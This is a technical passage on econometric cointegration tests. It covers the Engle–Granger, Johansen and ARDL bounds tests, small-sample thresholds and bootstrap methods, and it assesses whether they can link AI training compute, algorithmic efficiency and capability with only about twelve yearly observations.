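Engle and Granger applied the procedure to quarterly US consumption and income from 1947 to 1981. They first checked that each series had a unit root and that its changes did not. They then regressed consumption on income and got a slope of 0.23 and an R² of 0.99. The augmented test gave 3.1, right at the threshold. Because the added lags were not significant, they also ran the simpler version, which gave 4.3, above its threshold of 3.37. They also estimated an error-correction model, which, unlike the test, indicates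 which series adjusts. Consumption closed about 14% of the gap each quarter, while income showed no significant response to it.

For wages and prices, the same procedure gave statistics of −0.6 and 0.2, far from the threshold. For money and total output, the statistic was 3.23, just above the threshold, with the money stock on the left of the regression, but 3.13, just below it, with output on the left. Which variable goes on the left shouldn't matter in a long sample, but it can decide the result in a short one.

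The Engle–Granger test is attractive when data are scarce, because the levels regression above estimates only three coefficients. However, it assumes that every series is I(1), so the researcher has to test each one first, and an error at that stage carries over to the result. If capability and compute are trend-stationary, the residuals can be stationary even when the two series are unrelated. The test also assumes a single long-run relation among the series and doesn't show whether there are others.

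### Johansen: counting the relations in a system

Compute, algorithms and capability could have more than one long-run relation. Capability might follow effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency might follow training compute if, as Epoch AI suggests, better algorithms depend on larger experiments. Søren Johansen's test treats all the variables as a system and estimates how many such relations there are.

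Let x(t) be the list of the three variables, C(t), ln T(t) and ln A(t), and let Δ stand for the change from the year before. With one lagged change, the system is

Δx(t) = m + Πx(t − 1) + ΓΔx(t − 1) + e(t)

Here m is a vector of three constants, and Π and Γ are 3×3 matrices of coefficients. Each row of Π describes how one variable's change depends on last year's levels. The rank of Π is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others, and it equals the number of long-run relations.

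Suppose there is one relation, with k equal to 5, and both capability and compute respond to the gap. Π could then look like this:

| Change in | C(t − 1) | ln T(t − 1) | ln A(t − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ln T | 0.02 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| ln A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, −5, −5), so the rank is 1. These are the weights of the long-run relation, and the multipliers −0.3, 0.02 and 0 are the speeds at which the variables respond to the gap. If capability is 10 points too high for its effective compute, it falls by 3 points over the next year, other things equal. Over the same year, ln T rises by 0.2, which means 22% more compute and raises the capability level the relation predicts by 1 point. The gap therefore shrinks from 10 points to 6.

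If the rank is zero, past levels have no effect on any of the changes, and there is no long-run relation. A rank of 2 would fit the case in which algorithms also follow compute. If the rank is 3, every series is already stationary. The researcher first tests the hypothesis that the rank is zero. If it is rejected, the researcher tests a rank of at most 1, and so on until a hypothesis is not rejected.

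Johansen's method is the best choice when there may be several relations or when it is unclear which variables adjust. *ardl* (Kripfganz and Schneider, 2023), a guide to software for the bounds test, also recommends a system model for forecasts that must allow for feedback from the outcome to its causes. But Johansen's method requires estimating an equation for every variable. With three variables and one lagged change, each equation has seven coefficients, so the system has 21. Twelve yearly points leave ten usable years to estimate them.

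Unit roots also matter here. A stationary variable counts as a relation by itself because it returns to its mean regardless of the others. A rank of 1 could therefore mean that one of the series is stationary and none of them are linked.

### The ARDL model and the long-run multiplier

Pesaran, Shin and Smith (2001), in *Bounds Testing Approaches to the Analysis of Level Relationships*, set out a test for researchers who don't know whether their explanatory series are I(0) or I(1). It uses an autoregressive distributed lag (ARDL) model, which is a regression of a variable on its own past and on the present and past values of others. With one lag of each variable, the model for capability is

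C(t) = δ + φC(t − 1) + β₀ln T(t) + β₁ln T(t − 1) + γ₀ln A(t) + γ₁ln A(t − 1) + u(t)

δ is the intercept and u(t) is the error. The six coefficients are δ, φ, β₀, β₁, γ₀ and γ₁. The lagged terms allow compute and algorithms to take more than a year to have their full effect.

Subtracting C(t − 1) from both sides and writing ln T(t) as ln T(t − 1) + Δln T(t), and likewise for ln A, gives the error-correction form:

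ΔC(t) = δ − λC(t − 1) + π₁ln T(t − 1) + π₂ln A(t − 1) + β₀Δln T(t) + γ₀Δln A(t) + u(t)

where λ = 1 − φ, π₁ = β₀ + β₁ and π₂ = γ₀ + γ₁. It is the same model with the same six coefficients, but the three lagged levels, which carry any long-run relation, now stand apart from the year-to-year changes. If λ is 1, capability closes the whole gap within a year, and if λ is 0 it never closes any of it. Kripfganz and Schneider advise treating an estimate outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign that the model may be wrong.

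The long-run multiplier is the total eventual change in capability after a lasting one-unit rise in ln T. To find it, suppose all the variables have settled down, so that every change is zero. The equation then becomes

C = δ/λ + (π₁/λ)ln T + (π₂/λ)ln A

and the multiplier for compute is

π₁/λ = (β₀ + β₁)/(1 − φ)

If the working equation is right, this equals the compute slope k, and the multiplier for algorithms, π₂/λ, has the same value.

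If φ = 0.6, β₀ = 1.2 and β₁ = 0.8, the multiplier is 2.0/0.4 = 5. After a lasting one-unit rise in ln T, capability is 1.2 points higher in the first year, 2.7 in the second, 3.6 in the third and 4.2 in the fourth, and the gain approaches 5. In this model, permanently halving compute would lower capability by about 0.8 points in the first year and 3.5 points eventually. A forecaster who used only β₀ would underestimate the eventual loss by about three quarters.

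The ratio is hard to estimate when capability adjusts slowly. If the estimate of λ in the example were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the multiplier would double to 10, even with the same estimated effects of compute. At λ = 0 the ratio is undefined. The bounds test is therefore applied to the coefficients on the lagged levels, not to the multipliers.

### The F-test and its two thresholds

If there is no long-run relation, last year's levels don't help to predict this year's change in capability. The bounds test therefore begins with the hypothesis that λ, π₁ and π₂ are all zero. The researcher fits the error-correction form with the three lagged levels and without them, then compares the sums of squared errors:

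F = [(S₀ − S₁)/3] / [S₁/(n − 6)]

S₁ is the sum of squared errors of the full model, S₀ is the same sum for the model without the levels, 3 is the number of coefficients set to zero, and n − 6 is the number of usable years minus the number of coefficients in the full model. A large F means the model fits much worse without the levels.

F has the usual textbook formula, but the textbook thresholds don't apply. If capability has no long-run relation with the other series and no tendency to return to a level or trend of its own, it has a unit root, which changes the distribution of F. That distribution also depends on whether compute and algorithms are I(0) or I(1), so Pesaran and colleagues simulated both extremes, using 40,000 samples of 1,000 observations for each. When the explanatory series are I(1), they can drift along with capability by chance, so F has to be larger to count as evidence.

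Their simulations show that the thresholds for these extremes also cover the cases in between, in which some series are I(0) and others are I(1), or in which the explanatory series are cointegrated with each other. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore follow compute without invalidating the test. For two explanatory series and an intercept, the lower threshold at the 5% level is 3.79 and the upper one is 4.85. The researcher reads the result as follows:

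| F-statistic | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.79 | 2.9 | No link: the data don't show a long-run relation, whatever the type of series |
| Between 3.79 and 4.85 | 4.2 | Inconclusive: the answer depends on whether the explanatory series are I(0) or I(1) |
| Above 4.85 | 6.1 | Evidence that past levels matter, whatever the type of series |

If F is 4.2, a researcher who knew that compute and algorithms were both I(0) could reject the hypothesis of no relation, because the threshold would be 3.79. If the researcher knew instead that both were I(1) and not cointegrated with each other, the threshold would be above 4.2 and they could not reject the hypothesis. Short series seldom show which case applies, so the test is often inconclusive in the cases Pesaran and colleagues designed it for. *Bootstrap Cointegration Tests in ARDL Models* (Bertelli, Vacca and Zoia, 2022) avoids the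 inconclusive zone by simulating a threshold from the data being tested.

### Why a high F-statistic is not enough

A high F shows that at least one of λ, π₁ and π₂ is nonzero, but a long-run relation between capability and its inputs requires both λ and at least one of π₁ and π₂ to be nonzero. Pesaran and colleagues call the other two cases degenerate: λ is nonzero but π₁ and π₂ are both zero, or λ is zero but π₁ or π₂ is not.

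In one of them, λ is zero but π₁ or π₂ is not. Past levels of compute or algorithms then affect how fast capability grows, but capability doesn't move back toward a long-run level after departing from it. A t-test on λ can rule this out. The statistic is the coefficient on C(t − 1) divided by its standard error, and it should be well below zero if capability does move back. With two explanatory series and an intercept, the thresholds at the 5% level are −2.86 and −3.53. A value below −3.53 is evidence of correction, a value above −2.86 is not, and anything in between is inconclusive.

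In the other degenerate case, λ differs from zero but π₁ and π₂ are both zero. Capability then returns to its own mean or trend line regardless of compute and algorithms. This is plausible for AI because a capability index that rises by a steady number of points a year could be returning to its own straight trend line. Both the F-test and the t-test could then give strong results even though compute had no long-run effect.

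Kripfganz and Schneider therefore add a test of whether the long-run multipliers are zero. Ordinary thresholds are valid here, at least in long samples, because the earlier results already indicate that λ is positive. Bertelli and colleagues describe a similar F-test on the lagged levels of the explanatory variables alone. They also note that many published studies stop after the overall F-test and report a long-run relation without ruling out either degenerate case.

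Another common mistake is to overlook the bounds test's assumption that the level of capability has no effect on later changes in compute or algorithmic efficiency. In the Johansen example, that would require the 0.02 in the row for ln T to be zero. The assumption fails if compute catches up whenever models turn out better than expected. The assumption does allow a temporary response, in which a year of fast progress is followed by a year of faster growth in compute.

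Researchers sometimes try to handle feedback by running the bounds test several times, with a different variable on the left each time. Kripfganz and Schneider say this is not permissible, because each regression assumes away the influence that another is meant to measure. If the level of capability drives compute, Johansen's system is the appropriate model. If there is no such feedback and the aim is to explain capability alone, the bounds test is more efficient.

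### An application to British earnings

Pesaran and colleagues used the test to check whether real earnings in Britain had a long-run relation with productivity, unemployment, union membership and a measure of taxes and import prices. They had 104 quarterly observations from 1972 to 1997. Unit-root tests gave strong evidence of a unit root in only two of the five series, earnings and productivity. To use Engle–Granger, they would first have had to decide how to treat the other three.

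They ran the test with different numbers of lags, both with and without a straight-line trend. These are some of the results at the 5% level:

| Lags | Trend | F | Verdict on F | t | Verdict on t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 2.99 | No link | −2.26 | No link |
| 6 | Yes | 4.78 | Link | −2.44 | No link |
| 4 | No | 3.63 | Inconclusive | −3.02 | Inconclusive |
| 5 | No | 5.23 | Link | −4.00 | Link |
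| 6 | No | 5.42 | Link | −3.48 | Inconclusive |

Pesaran and colleagues conclude that, overall, the tests support a long-run relation. They prefer the lower rows because the trend was not statistically significant and because, with too few lags, the errors were correlated from one quarter to the next, which violates an assumption of the test. But only the model with five lags and no trend passes both tests, and it passes the t-test's threshold of −3.99 by 0.01.

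They then compared 16,807 ARDL models with different combinations of lags and estimated long-run multipliers from the one they selected. A 1% rise in productivity went with a 1.06% rise in real earnings in the long run, with a standard error of 0.05, and earnings closed about 23% of any gap from their long-run level each quarter. These estimates are plausible and fairly precise, but even with 104 observations and a well-developed theory of wages, the test result depended on the number of lags. Twelve yearly observations leave hardly any room to vary that number.

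### Intercepts, trends and excluded series

The thresholds depend on whether the model includes an intercept or a trend. They also depend on whether the F-test treats that term as restricted, meaning that it belongs to the long-run relation and disappears along with the lagged levels. Pesaran and colleagues distinguish five cases. These are their 5% thresholds for two explanatory series:

| Terms in the model | F, lower | F, upper | t, lower | t, upper |
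|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intercept, no trend | 2.72 | 3.83 | −1.95 | −3.02 |
| Restricted intercept, no trend | 3.10 | 3.87 | −2.86 | −3.53 |
| Intercept, no trend | 3.79 | 4.85 | −2.86 | −3.53 |
| Intercept, restricted trend | 3.88 | 4.61 | −3.41 | −3.95 |
| Intercept, unrestricted trend | 4.87 | 5.85 | −3.41 | −3.95 |

Capability has a clear upward trend, so the first two rows are unsuitable. Kripfganz and Schneider recommend an intercept without a trend only if the outcome's growth comes entirely from growth in the explanatory variables. For AI, this would mean nothing outside training compute and algorithmic efficiency has steadily raised capability. Extra compute used when a model answers is an obvious exception, unless the researcher counts it as part of A.

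Leaving out the trend can also create a false link. If capability and compute each return to their own straight line, ln T can stand in for the missing trend because it has risen almost as steadily as time. Its coefficient will then differ from zero, and compute will appear to have a long-run effect. A restricted trend is safer when the source of the growth is unknown, but it adds a coefficient. An unrestricted trend is hard to justify because it would imply that, without a long-run relation, capability's yearly gains steadily grow or shrink.

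The bounds test excludes I(2) series, which become stationary only after differencing twice. Training compute would be I(2) if its growth rate were a random walk, so that a shock to growth in one year carried over into growth in every later year. Neither of the test's thresholds would then be valid. Anyone who believes that AI progress has repeatedly and permanently sped up has reason to suspect an I(2) series. The bounds test avoids the choice between I(0) and I(1), but if a series might be I(2), a researcher still has to test its yearly changes for a unit root to rule that out.

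The test also excludes explosive series, in which the effect of a shock grows over time. The raw time horizon could behave like this, since every later doubling would also double an early lead. Taking its logarithm removes that source of explosive behaviour.

### Setting up the test with twelve yearly points

No published study appears to have applied any of these three tests to AI compute and capability. Suppose a researcher had twelve yearly values of C, ln T and ln A. That is more than either capability series has so far, and the time-horizon series would not have twelve until 2030. Suppose also that the values of A come from experiments, because values inferred from C and T would be linked to them by construction.

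The one-lag model above has six coefficients. The first year serves only as the lagged value for the second, which leaves eleven usable years. A second lag reduces the usable years to ten and adds a coefficient for each of the three variables. In general, a model with two explanatory series, an intercept and p lags of each variable has 3p + 3 coefficients, and a trend adds one more.

| Lags of each variable | Trend | Coefficients | Usable years | Years left to estimate the error |
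|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 1 | Yes | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 | No | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has as many coefficients as years, so it passes through every point exactly, as a straight line passes through any two points. S₁ and the number of years left over are both zero, so the denominator of F is zero divided by zero and the test can't be run.

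Letting software choose the number of lags makes this worse. Kripfganz and Schneider recommend choosing lags with an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and subtracts a penalty for each coefficient. The reward for a perfect fit is infinite and outweighs the usual finite penalties, so an automatic search that included the ten-coefficient model would select it over all the others, even though it contains no information about the size of a typical error.

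In practice, the researcher would have to use one lag. Suppose that the full model leaves a sum of squared errors of 10 and that the sum rises to 40 without the lagged levels. Then

F = [(40 − 10)/3] / [10/5] = 10/2 = 5.0

This is above the upper threshold of 4.85, which would indicate a link at the 5% level. The researcher would then run the t-test. If the estimate of λ were 0.40 with a standard error of 0.13, the t-statistic would be −3.1. This lies between the thresholds of −2.86 and −3.53, so the t-test, and therefore the whole procedure, would be inconclusive.

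Even the result for F is doubtful. The threshold of 4.85 comes from samples of 1,000 observations. With only five residual degrees of freedom, the ordinary F-test for stationary data has a higher threshold, 5.41. Kripfganz and Schneider provide thresholds adjusted for sample size, but only when there are at least twice as many usable observations as coefficients, and they note that researchers usually want a much higher ratio. A model with six coefficients would need twelve usable years, one more than the researcher has. Adding a trend raises the minimum to fourteen usable years, or fifteen yearly points. The two-lag model with a trend would need 22 yearly points.

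The researcher could instead simplify the model by dropping ln T(t − 1) and ln A(t − 1) from the ARDL equation, which leaves four coefficients for eleven years, enough to satisfy the minimum. The model then assumes that capability starts moving towards its new level in the year either input changes, and at the same proportional rate for both. Another option is to replace ln T and ln A with their sum, ln(A × T), and keep its lag. This also leaves four coefficients, and the F thresholds become 4.94 and 5.73 because there is only one explanatory series. But this version assumes that compute and algorithms have equal effects, so its estimates can't show whether they do.

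Either simplification is defensible if the researcher commits to it before looking at the results. Trying several and reporting the one that finds a link would raise the false-positive rate above the stated 5%. For this reason, Pesaran and colleagues leave the coefficients on lagged changes unrestricted during the test and simplify their model only afterwards. With twelve yearly points, a researcher who did the same with two lags would have one degree of freedom left to estimate the error, or none if the model included a trend.

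## How the tests behave with ten to thirty observations

Researchers often choose the bounds test because their series are short. Akusta (2025), in *Is Jobless Growth Valid in Türkiye?*, applies it to 23 annual observations of unemployment, inflation and four sectors of the Turkish economy, and states that it "provides reliable results especially in small samples". Wang and Sua (2025), in *Exploring Trade Openness and Logistics Efficiency in the G20 Economies*, make a similar claim for a bootstrap version of the test, which they apply to data for 2007 to 2023. If the claim were right, the test would suit AI series well.

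A reliable test needs the right size and enough power. Size is how often the test reports a relation when there is none, which should be 5% for a test at the 5% level. Power is how often it detects a relation that exists. Simulations can measure both because the researcher generates the data and knows whether it contains a relation.

### Where the small-sample claim comes from

The claim probably grew out of work on estimation. Applied papers often trace the ARDL approach to *An Autoregressive Distributed Lag Modelling Approach to Cointegration Analysis*, by Pesaran and Shin (1995). A later version of that paper showed that the estimated long-run coefficients approach their true values unusually fast as the sample grows, and that ordinary thresholds apply to them. This result concerns the size of a long-run effect, assuming one exists. It doesn't show that 20 observations are enough to test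 whether one exists. Both the proof and the original thresholds of the bounds test are for long samples.

*Have Your Cake and Eat It Too?* (Philips 2018) provides better support. It compares the bounds test with older cointegration tests in simulations and finds that the bounds test does better in a variety of situations. With 80 time points or fewer, the bounds test tended to report fewer false relations than the Engle–Granger or Johansen tests. This is a good reason to prefer it to those tests, but it may still make too many mistakes.

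### Thresholds for short samples

Kripfganz and Schneider (2020), in *Response Surface Regressions for Critical Value Bounds and Approximate p-values*, measured how much the correct thresholds change when the sample is short. They simulated 10 million samples of unrelated series for each of 9,498 setups, which differed in the number of observations, lags and explanatory series and in the treatment of the intercept and trend. They calculated the test statistics for each sample. The correct 5% threshold for a setup is the value that F exceeds in 5% of its samples. They then fitted a formula that predicts the threshold for setups in between.

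For two explanatory series, one lag and an intercept without a trend, the formula gives these 5% thresholds:

| Observations | F, lower | F, upper | t, upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.96 | 6.56 | −3.79 |
| 30 | 4.27 | 5.58 | −3.64 |
| 50 | 4.01 | 5.15 | −3.59 |
| 80 | 3.90 | 4.98 | −3.56 |
| Very many | 3.80 | 4.82 | −3.53 |

The last row differs slightly from the 3.79 and 4.85 of Pesaran and colleagues, who used far fewer artificial samples. With 18 observations, F must be 36% higher than in a long sample to count as evidence of a long-run link whatever the type of series. The width of the inconclusive zone also grows, from 1.0 to 1.6. The threshold for the t-test changes much less.

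A researcher who uses the long-sample thresholds on a short series will too often find a relation that doesn't exist. Kripfganz and Schneider calculate that with four explanatory series and 30 observations, an F-test at the stated 5% level has a false-positive rate of 11.2%. With 80 observations the rate is still 6.7%. For the t-test, the gap between the actual and stated rates is mostly below two percentage points.

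Narayan had already published short-sample thresholds in 2005, for samples of 30 to 80 observations in steps of five and for models without lagged changes. For such a model with 30 observations and two explanatory series, the formula gives an upper threshold of 5.49, about 0.7 above the long-sample value. Kripfganz and Schneider consider Narayan's values less precise than their own, because he ran fewer simulations and chance made some of his thresholds rise with the sample size when they should fall.

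They also show how much the correction can matter. In 2001, Mills and Pentecost reported a long-run relation between Hungary's output and its real exchange rate, money supply and wages, based on 22 usable observations. Their F-statistics were 4.55 with a restricted trend and 5.68 with an unrestricted one. The table gives the p-value of each, which is the chance of getting a statistic at least that large when there is no relation. Each p-value is a range because it depends on whether the explanatory series are I(0) or I(1).

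| Thresholds | Restricted trend | Unrestricted trend |
|---|---|---|
| Long sample | 0.6% to 3.0% | 0.5% to 2.3% |
| Adjusted for sample size | 4.6% to 10.4% | 3.3% to 8.1% |
| Adjusted for sample size and five short-run coefficients | 5.1% to 12.5% | 4.0% to 9.9% |

Both tests find a relation at the 5% level under the long-sample thresholds. After the full adjustment, one finds no relation and the other is inconclusive. The t-statistic of −2.94 is too close to zero to support a relation even at the 10% level. The data and model are the same in every row, so the original finding came from the choice of threshold.

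Akusta does not adjust for sample size and compares an F-statistic of 5.56 with an upper threshold of 3.38. The number of coefficients is a bigger problem. With the lags the software selected, the model has 16 coefficients, and only 21 of the 23 annual observations are usable. That leaves five degrees of freedom for estimating the error, as few as in the twelve-year AI example. Kripfganz and Schneider's rule of at least two usable observations per coefficient would require 32 usable years.

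Even the smallest simulated sample, with 18 observations, is too long for AI series. For 12 observations, the formula gives an upper threshold of about 8.0, but this is an extrapolation, and the six-coefficient model breaks the two-to-one rule at that length. The true threshold could be well above or below 8.0, but it is very unlikely to be near 4.85, so the invented F of 5.0 in the twelve-year example should not count as a finding.

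Johansen's test has a harder time in short samples because it estimates an equation for every variable. Yin-Wong Cheung and Kon Lai showed by simulation in 1993 that with long-sample thresholds it finds cointegration too often, and that the error grows with the number of variables and lags relative to the sample. A common correction multiplies the test statistic by

(n − pm)/n

where n is the number of usable observations, p the number of variables and m the number of lags of their levels. With three variables and two lags, the factor is 0.79 for 28 usable years and 0.4 for ten. With ten usable years, the raw statistic would therefore have to be 2.5 times the long-sample threshold. A correction that large is itself a sign that the long-sample theory no longer describes the test.

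### How often the tests find a real relation

Using the correct threshold brings a test's size, or false-positive rate, to the intended level, but it does not fix low power. Raising the threshold for F from 4.82 to 6.56 leads to fewer false findings, but the test also misses more real relationships.

*Bootstrapping the Autoregressive Distributed Lag Test for Cointegration* (McNown, Sam and Goh, 2016) measured power with one explanatory series and samples of 50 and 100 observations. In one group of designs, the outcome closed half of any gap from the long-run relation each period, and the explanatory series didn't respond to the gap. With 50 observations, the ordinary F-test found the relation in 96% of samples, or 89% when the short-run dynamics were more complicated. With 100 observations, the test nearly always found the relation. When the explanatory series also responded to the gap, as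 compute would if good models attracted investment, the figures for 50 observations fell from 96% to 77% and from 89% to 62%.

These results are encouraging for someone with 50 observations and a relation that restores itself quickly. A rough formula shows what happens with fewer. Let ρ be the fraction of a gap that survives from one year to the next, so that ρ = 1 − λ. In a long sample, the standard error of an estimate of ρ is about √((1 − ρ²)/n), and its distance from a unit root is 1 − ρ. Dividing the distance by the standard error gives the typical size of the t-statistic:

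√(n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))

With ρ at 0.5 and 50 observations, the typical statistic is 4.1. This is well beyond the long-sample threshold of 3.22 for one explanatory series, which fits the high power in the simulations. With 12 observations, the typical statistic is 2.0, well short of the threshold, even though the relation is just as strong. If capability closed only 30% of a gap each year, the typical statistic with 12 observations would be 1.5.

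The formula leaves out the bias of short samples, so it can't give the exact power at 12 observations. The published simulations can't either:

| Study | What it simulated | Smallest sample |
|---|---|---|
| Kripfganz and Schneider | Thresholds for the bounds test | 18 |
| Narayan | Thresholds for the bounds test | 30 |
| McNown and colleagues | Size and power, ordinary and bootstrap tests | 50 |
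| Bertelli and colleagues | Size and power, ordinary and bootstrap tests | 200 |

These studies don't establish the right thresholds or the power of the tests at 10 to 15 observations, the length of the AI series. A researcher could estimate both for a particular model by simulating it at that length, and should do so before looking at the data.

### Weak tests for unit roots

Even the bounds test requires some unit-root tests, and Engle–Granger requires one for every series.

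The same formula shows roughly how little these tests can detect. Suppose each shock to capability fades by 30% a year, so the series is trend-stationary with ρ at 0.7. With a trend in the model, the long-sample threshold is about 3.41. The typical statistic is 1.5 with 12 years of data and reaches 3.41 only with about 66 years. Short samples tend to make ρ look smaller than it is, so the 66-year figure is somewhat too pessimistic, but even half that is longer than any AI series.

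Tests on a short series usually fail to reject a unit root, whether or not the series has one. Akusta ran two standard tests on each of the six Turkish series, couldn't reject a unit root in any of them, and classed them all as I(1). With 23 years of data and ρ = 0.7, the typical test statistic would be about 2.0, so stationary series could easily have produced the same results.

Wrongly assuming that the outcome has a unit root can lead a researcher to report a long-run link that doesn't exist. McNown and colleagues simulated an outcome that returned to its own mean and had no relation to the explanatory series, the degenerate case in which only λ is nonzero. With 50 observations, the F-test was significant in 96% to 97% of samples and the t-test in 98%. Both tests were working properly, since past levels of the outcome did predict its changes. But a researcher who assumed a unit root and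 ran only these two tests would have reported a long-run link almost every time. An extra test on the lagged level of the explanatory series alone was significant in only 3% to 4% of samples.

For AI, this is perhaps the most likely way to find a false link, so the extra test is essential. However, nobody has established how well it works with twelve observations.

### Choosing the lags

In their software guide, Kripfganz and Schneider recommend setting a low maximum number of lags for short samples before using an information criterion to select among combinations of lags. Every candidate model has to use the same years, so a high maximum reduces the number of observations even if the selected model has only one lag.

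With a maximum of two lags, three series and twelve yearly points, there are 18 candidate models for ten usable years. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the stricter of the two usual criteria at this length, accepts an extra coefficient if

n ln(S₀/S₁) > ln n

where S₀ and S₁ are the sums of squared errors without and with it. For ten years, the extra coefficient has to cut the errors by 21%. That sounds demanding, but a model that already has six coefficients leaves so few years over that a useless seventh one passes by chance about 44% of the time. With 100 usable observations, it would pass about 4% of the time. These figures use ordinary regression theory for a single comparison, and a search through 18 models offers many more chances.

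Searching for the best lags also partly invalidates the thresholds, because Kripfganz and Schneider calculated them for a number of lags fixed in advance. If the software chose the lags because they fitted these particular ten years, the errors look smaller than they are, which raises F.

### Correlated errors

Kripfganz and Schneider tried their thresholds on data with shocks that were correlated over time. The test usually found only modestly too many relations, provided the model had enough lags to absorb the correlation, but a model fitted to twelve observations can include only a few lags.

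Checking the errors for year-to-year correlation afterwards doesn't help much either. The standard error of the estimated correlation is about 1/√n, or 0.29 with twelve observations, so the estimate has to exceed about 0.57 to be significant at the 5% level. The check will therefore often miss a true correlation of 0.5. But a correlation of that size makes the real standard error of even a simple average of twelve values about 1.6 times what the usual formula gives, which would reduce a t-statistic of 2.5 to about 1.5.

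Correlated errors are likely in AI data, because lucky records persist and a wrong guess about how much compute a developer uses can affect several of its models in a row. Akusta reports a p-value of 0.28 for the test of correlated errors, but with only 21 usable years and 16 coefficients, this is weak evidence that the errors are uncorrelated.

### When the denominator is close to zero

Forecasters want the long-run multiplier, π₁/λ, but its estimate is especially unstable in short samples. In the earlier example, π₁ was 2.0 and λ was 0.40, which gives a multiplier of 5. If λ has a standard error of 0.13 and the model has five residual degrees of freedom, the 95% interval for λ is 0.07 to 0.73. Even if π₁ were known exactly, the multiplier could be anywhere from 2.7 to 30.

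Software usually reports a much tidier interval, calculated with the delta method, which Kripfganz and Schneider describe for this purpose. The method treats the ratio as if it changed linearly with errors in λ. Here it gives an interval from 0.8 to 9.2, centred on 5. The upper limit is too low because a small λ raises the ratio far more than a large λ lowers it.

If the estimate of λ were 0.25 with the same standard error, its interval would include zero. The data would then be compatible with any multiplier above 3.4 and with large negative ones. No finite interval can cover all these values, but the delta method would still give one, from about −3 to 19.

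The estimate of λ also tends to be too high. For a series that depends on its own past and an unknown mean, the average bias in the estimate of ρ is approximately −(1 + 3ρ)/n, a standard result. With ρ at 0.7 and twelve observations, the bias is about −0.26, so a series that closes 30% of a gap each year would appear, on average, to close 56%. A forecaster who relied on that estimate would expect the effects of a compute slowdown to arrive much sooner than they actually would.

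In Akusta's study, the estimated speed of adjustment is 0.118 a year, so dividing by it to get a long-run effect multiplies the numerator, and any error in it, by about 8.5. The long-run coefficient for industry is −4.06 in the ARDL model but −1.90 and −2.08 by two other methods. For inflation, the ARDL figure of −0.55 is about five times the others. Akusta treats the agreement in sign as confirmation, but the disagreement in size would matter more to anyone who wanted to know how large the effect is.

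### Why monthly data add little

Using quarterly or monthly data instead of yearly data adds observations but does little to improve tests of whether a series is a random walk, because their power depends mainly on the number of years covered. Robert Shiller and Pierre Perron showed this in 1985, and Craig Hakkio and Mark Rush extended the point to cointegration in 1991.

The formula for the typical t-statistic shows why. If 70% of a gap survives for a year, then 0.7^(1/12), or 97.1%, survives for a month. Moving to monthly data multiplies n by twelve but brings ρ much closer to one, and the two changes almost cancel:

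| Data | Observations | Share of gap surviving each period | Typical t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years, yearly | 12 | 0.700 | 1.46 |
| 12 years, quarterly | 48 | 0.915 | 1.46 |
| 12 years, monthly | 144 | 0.971 | 1.46 |
| 24 years, yearly | 24 | 0.700 | 2.06 |

Adding twelve more years of yearly data helps the tests far more than adding 132 monthly values from the same period. To tell whether capability returns to its long-run relation, we need to see it drift away and come back, preferably several times. If half of a gap takes about two years to close, twelve years contain only a few such episodes, however often we measure capability. For the quarterly values of the ECI, the same formula gives a typical statistic of only 0.8.

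More frequent data help to estimate short-run responses, such as how many months pass between a large training run and a new record, and they leave more observations for estimating the error. But they also make it easy to overestimate how much one knows about the long run. A researcher with 144 monthly values would use the threshold for a sample of 144 and get no warning from the software, but would have about as much information about it as 12 annual values provide.

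### Bootstrap tests

A bootstrap calculates the threshold from the researcher's own data. In McNown and colleagues' version, the researcher fits the model without the long-run terms and saves the errors. The computer draws from those errors at random, with replacement, and uses them with the fitted model to build perhaps 1,000 artificial samples of the same length as the original. These samples are therefore generated without a long-run relation. The computer calculates the test statistic for each one, and the threshold is the value that 5% of these statistics exceed.

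In simulations with 50 observations, the ordinary t-test found a relation in only about 1% of samples without one in several designs, when it should have done so in 5%. The bootstrap test came close to 5% in most of those designs. Bootstrapping also raised power by an average of 3 percentage points for the F-test and 11 for the t-test. However, in some designs without any relation, the bootstrap t-test still found one in 9% of samples.

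Bertelli and colleagues object that McNown and colleagues left the current year's change in the explanatory series out of their model. In one of Bertelli and colleagues' designs with no relation and 200 observations, a bootstrap F-test reported a relation in 4% of samples when the model included that term and in 90% when it did not. Their simulations also show that the bootstrap test has more power than the ordinary one. In a difficult design, also with 200 observations, the bootstrap F-test detected the lagged levels in 73% of samples, while the ordinary test detected them in 49% and was inconclusive in another 18%.

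With twelve yearly points, the bootstrap would have about eleven errors to draw from. It can't generate a shock larger than any in those eleven years, except through a small rescaling. It also relies on the fitted short-run coefficients, which are poorly estimated, and it draws the errors independently, which removes any correlation the model has missed. Its thresholds may still be better than those for long samples. But the bootstrap adds no information about the long run, and the lack of information is the main reason twelve years are inadequate.

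Bootstrap resampling treats filled-in values as if they had been observed. This is a problem for Wang and Sua's claim that it gives reliable estimates even with small samples, because they have several countries but only 17 years of data, and they used a machine-learning method to predict missing values from the rest. An AI researcher who filled in the compute of closed models and then ran a bootstrap would get a threshold estimated as if the guesses were observations.

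### Bounds on the long-run multiplier

Clayton Webb, Suzanna Linn and Matthew Lebo proposed testing the long-run multiplier directly, without first classifying the series. The researcher divides the estimated multiplier by its standard error and compares the result with two thresholds, as in the bounds test. The thresholds cover the range from stationary data to data with unit roots.

This approach helps with short series because it doesn't require unit-root tests, which are nearly useless with so few observations. It also tests the long-run multiplier, which is the quantity forecasters care about. But the statistic uses the same ratio and standard error as before, so a λ close to zero still causes problems. The outer threshold is also well above 2, so an inconclusive result is likely when the multiplier is imprecisely estimated. Rejecting a multiplier of zero would also not establish whether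 it is 3 or 30.

### Low-frequency inference

Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson separate slow movements from fast ones by replacing each series with a few weighted averages, whose weights follow slow waves across the sample. One average compares the beginning with the end, the next compares the middle with both ends, and so on. The first q averages capture movements with periods longer than about 2n/q years. The method leaves out faster movements, so the researcher doesn't need to model short-run dynamics or choose lags.

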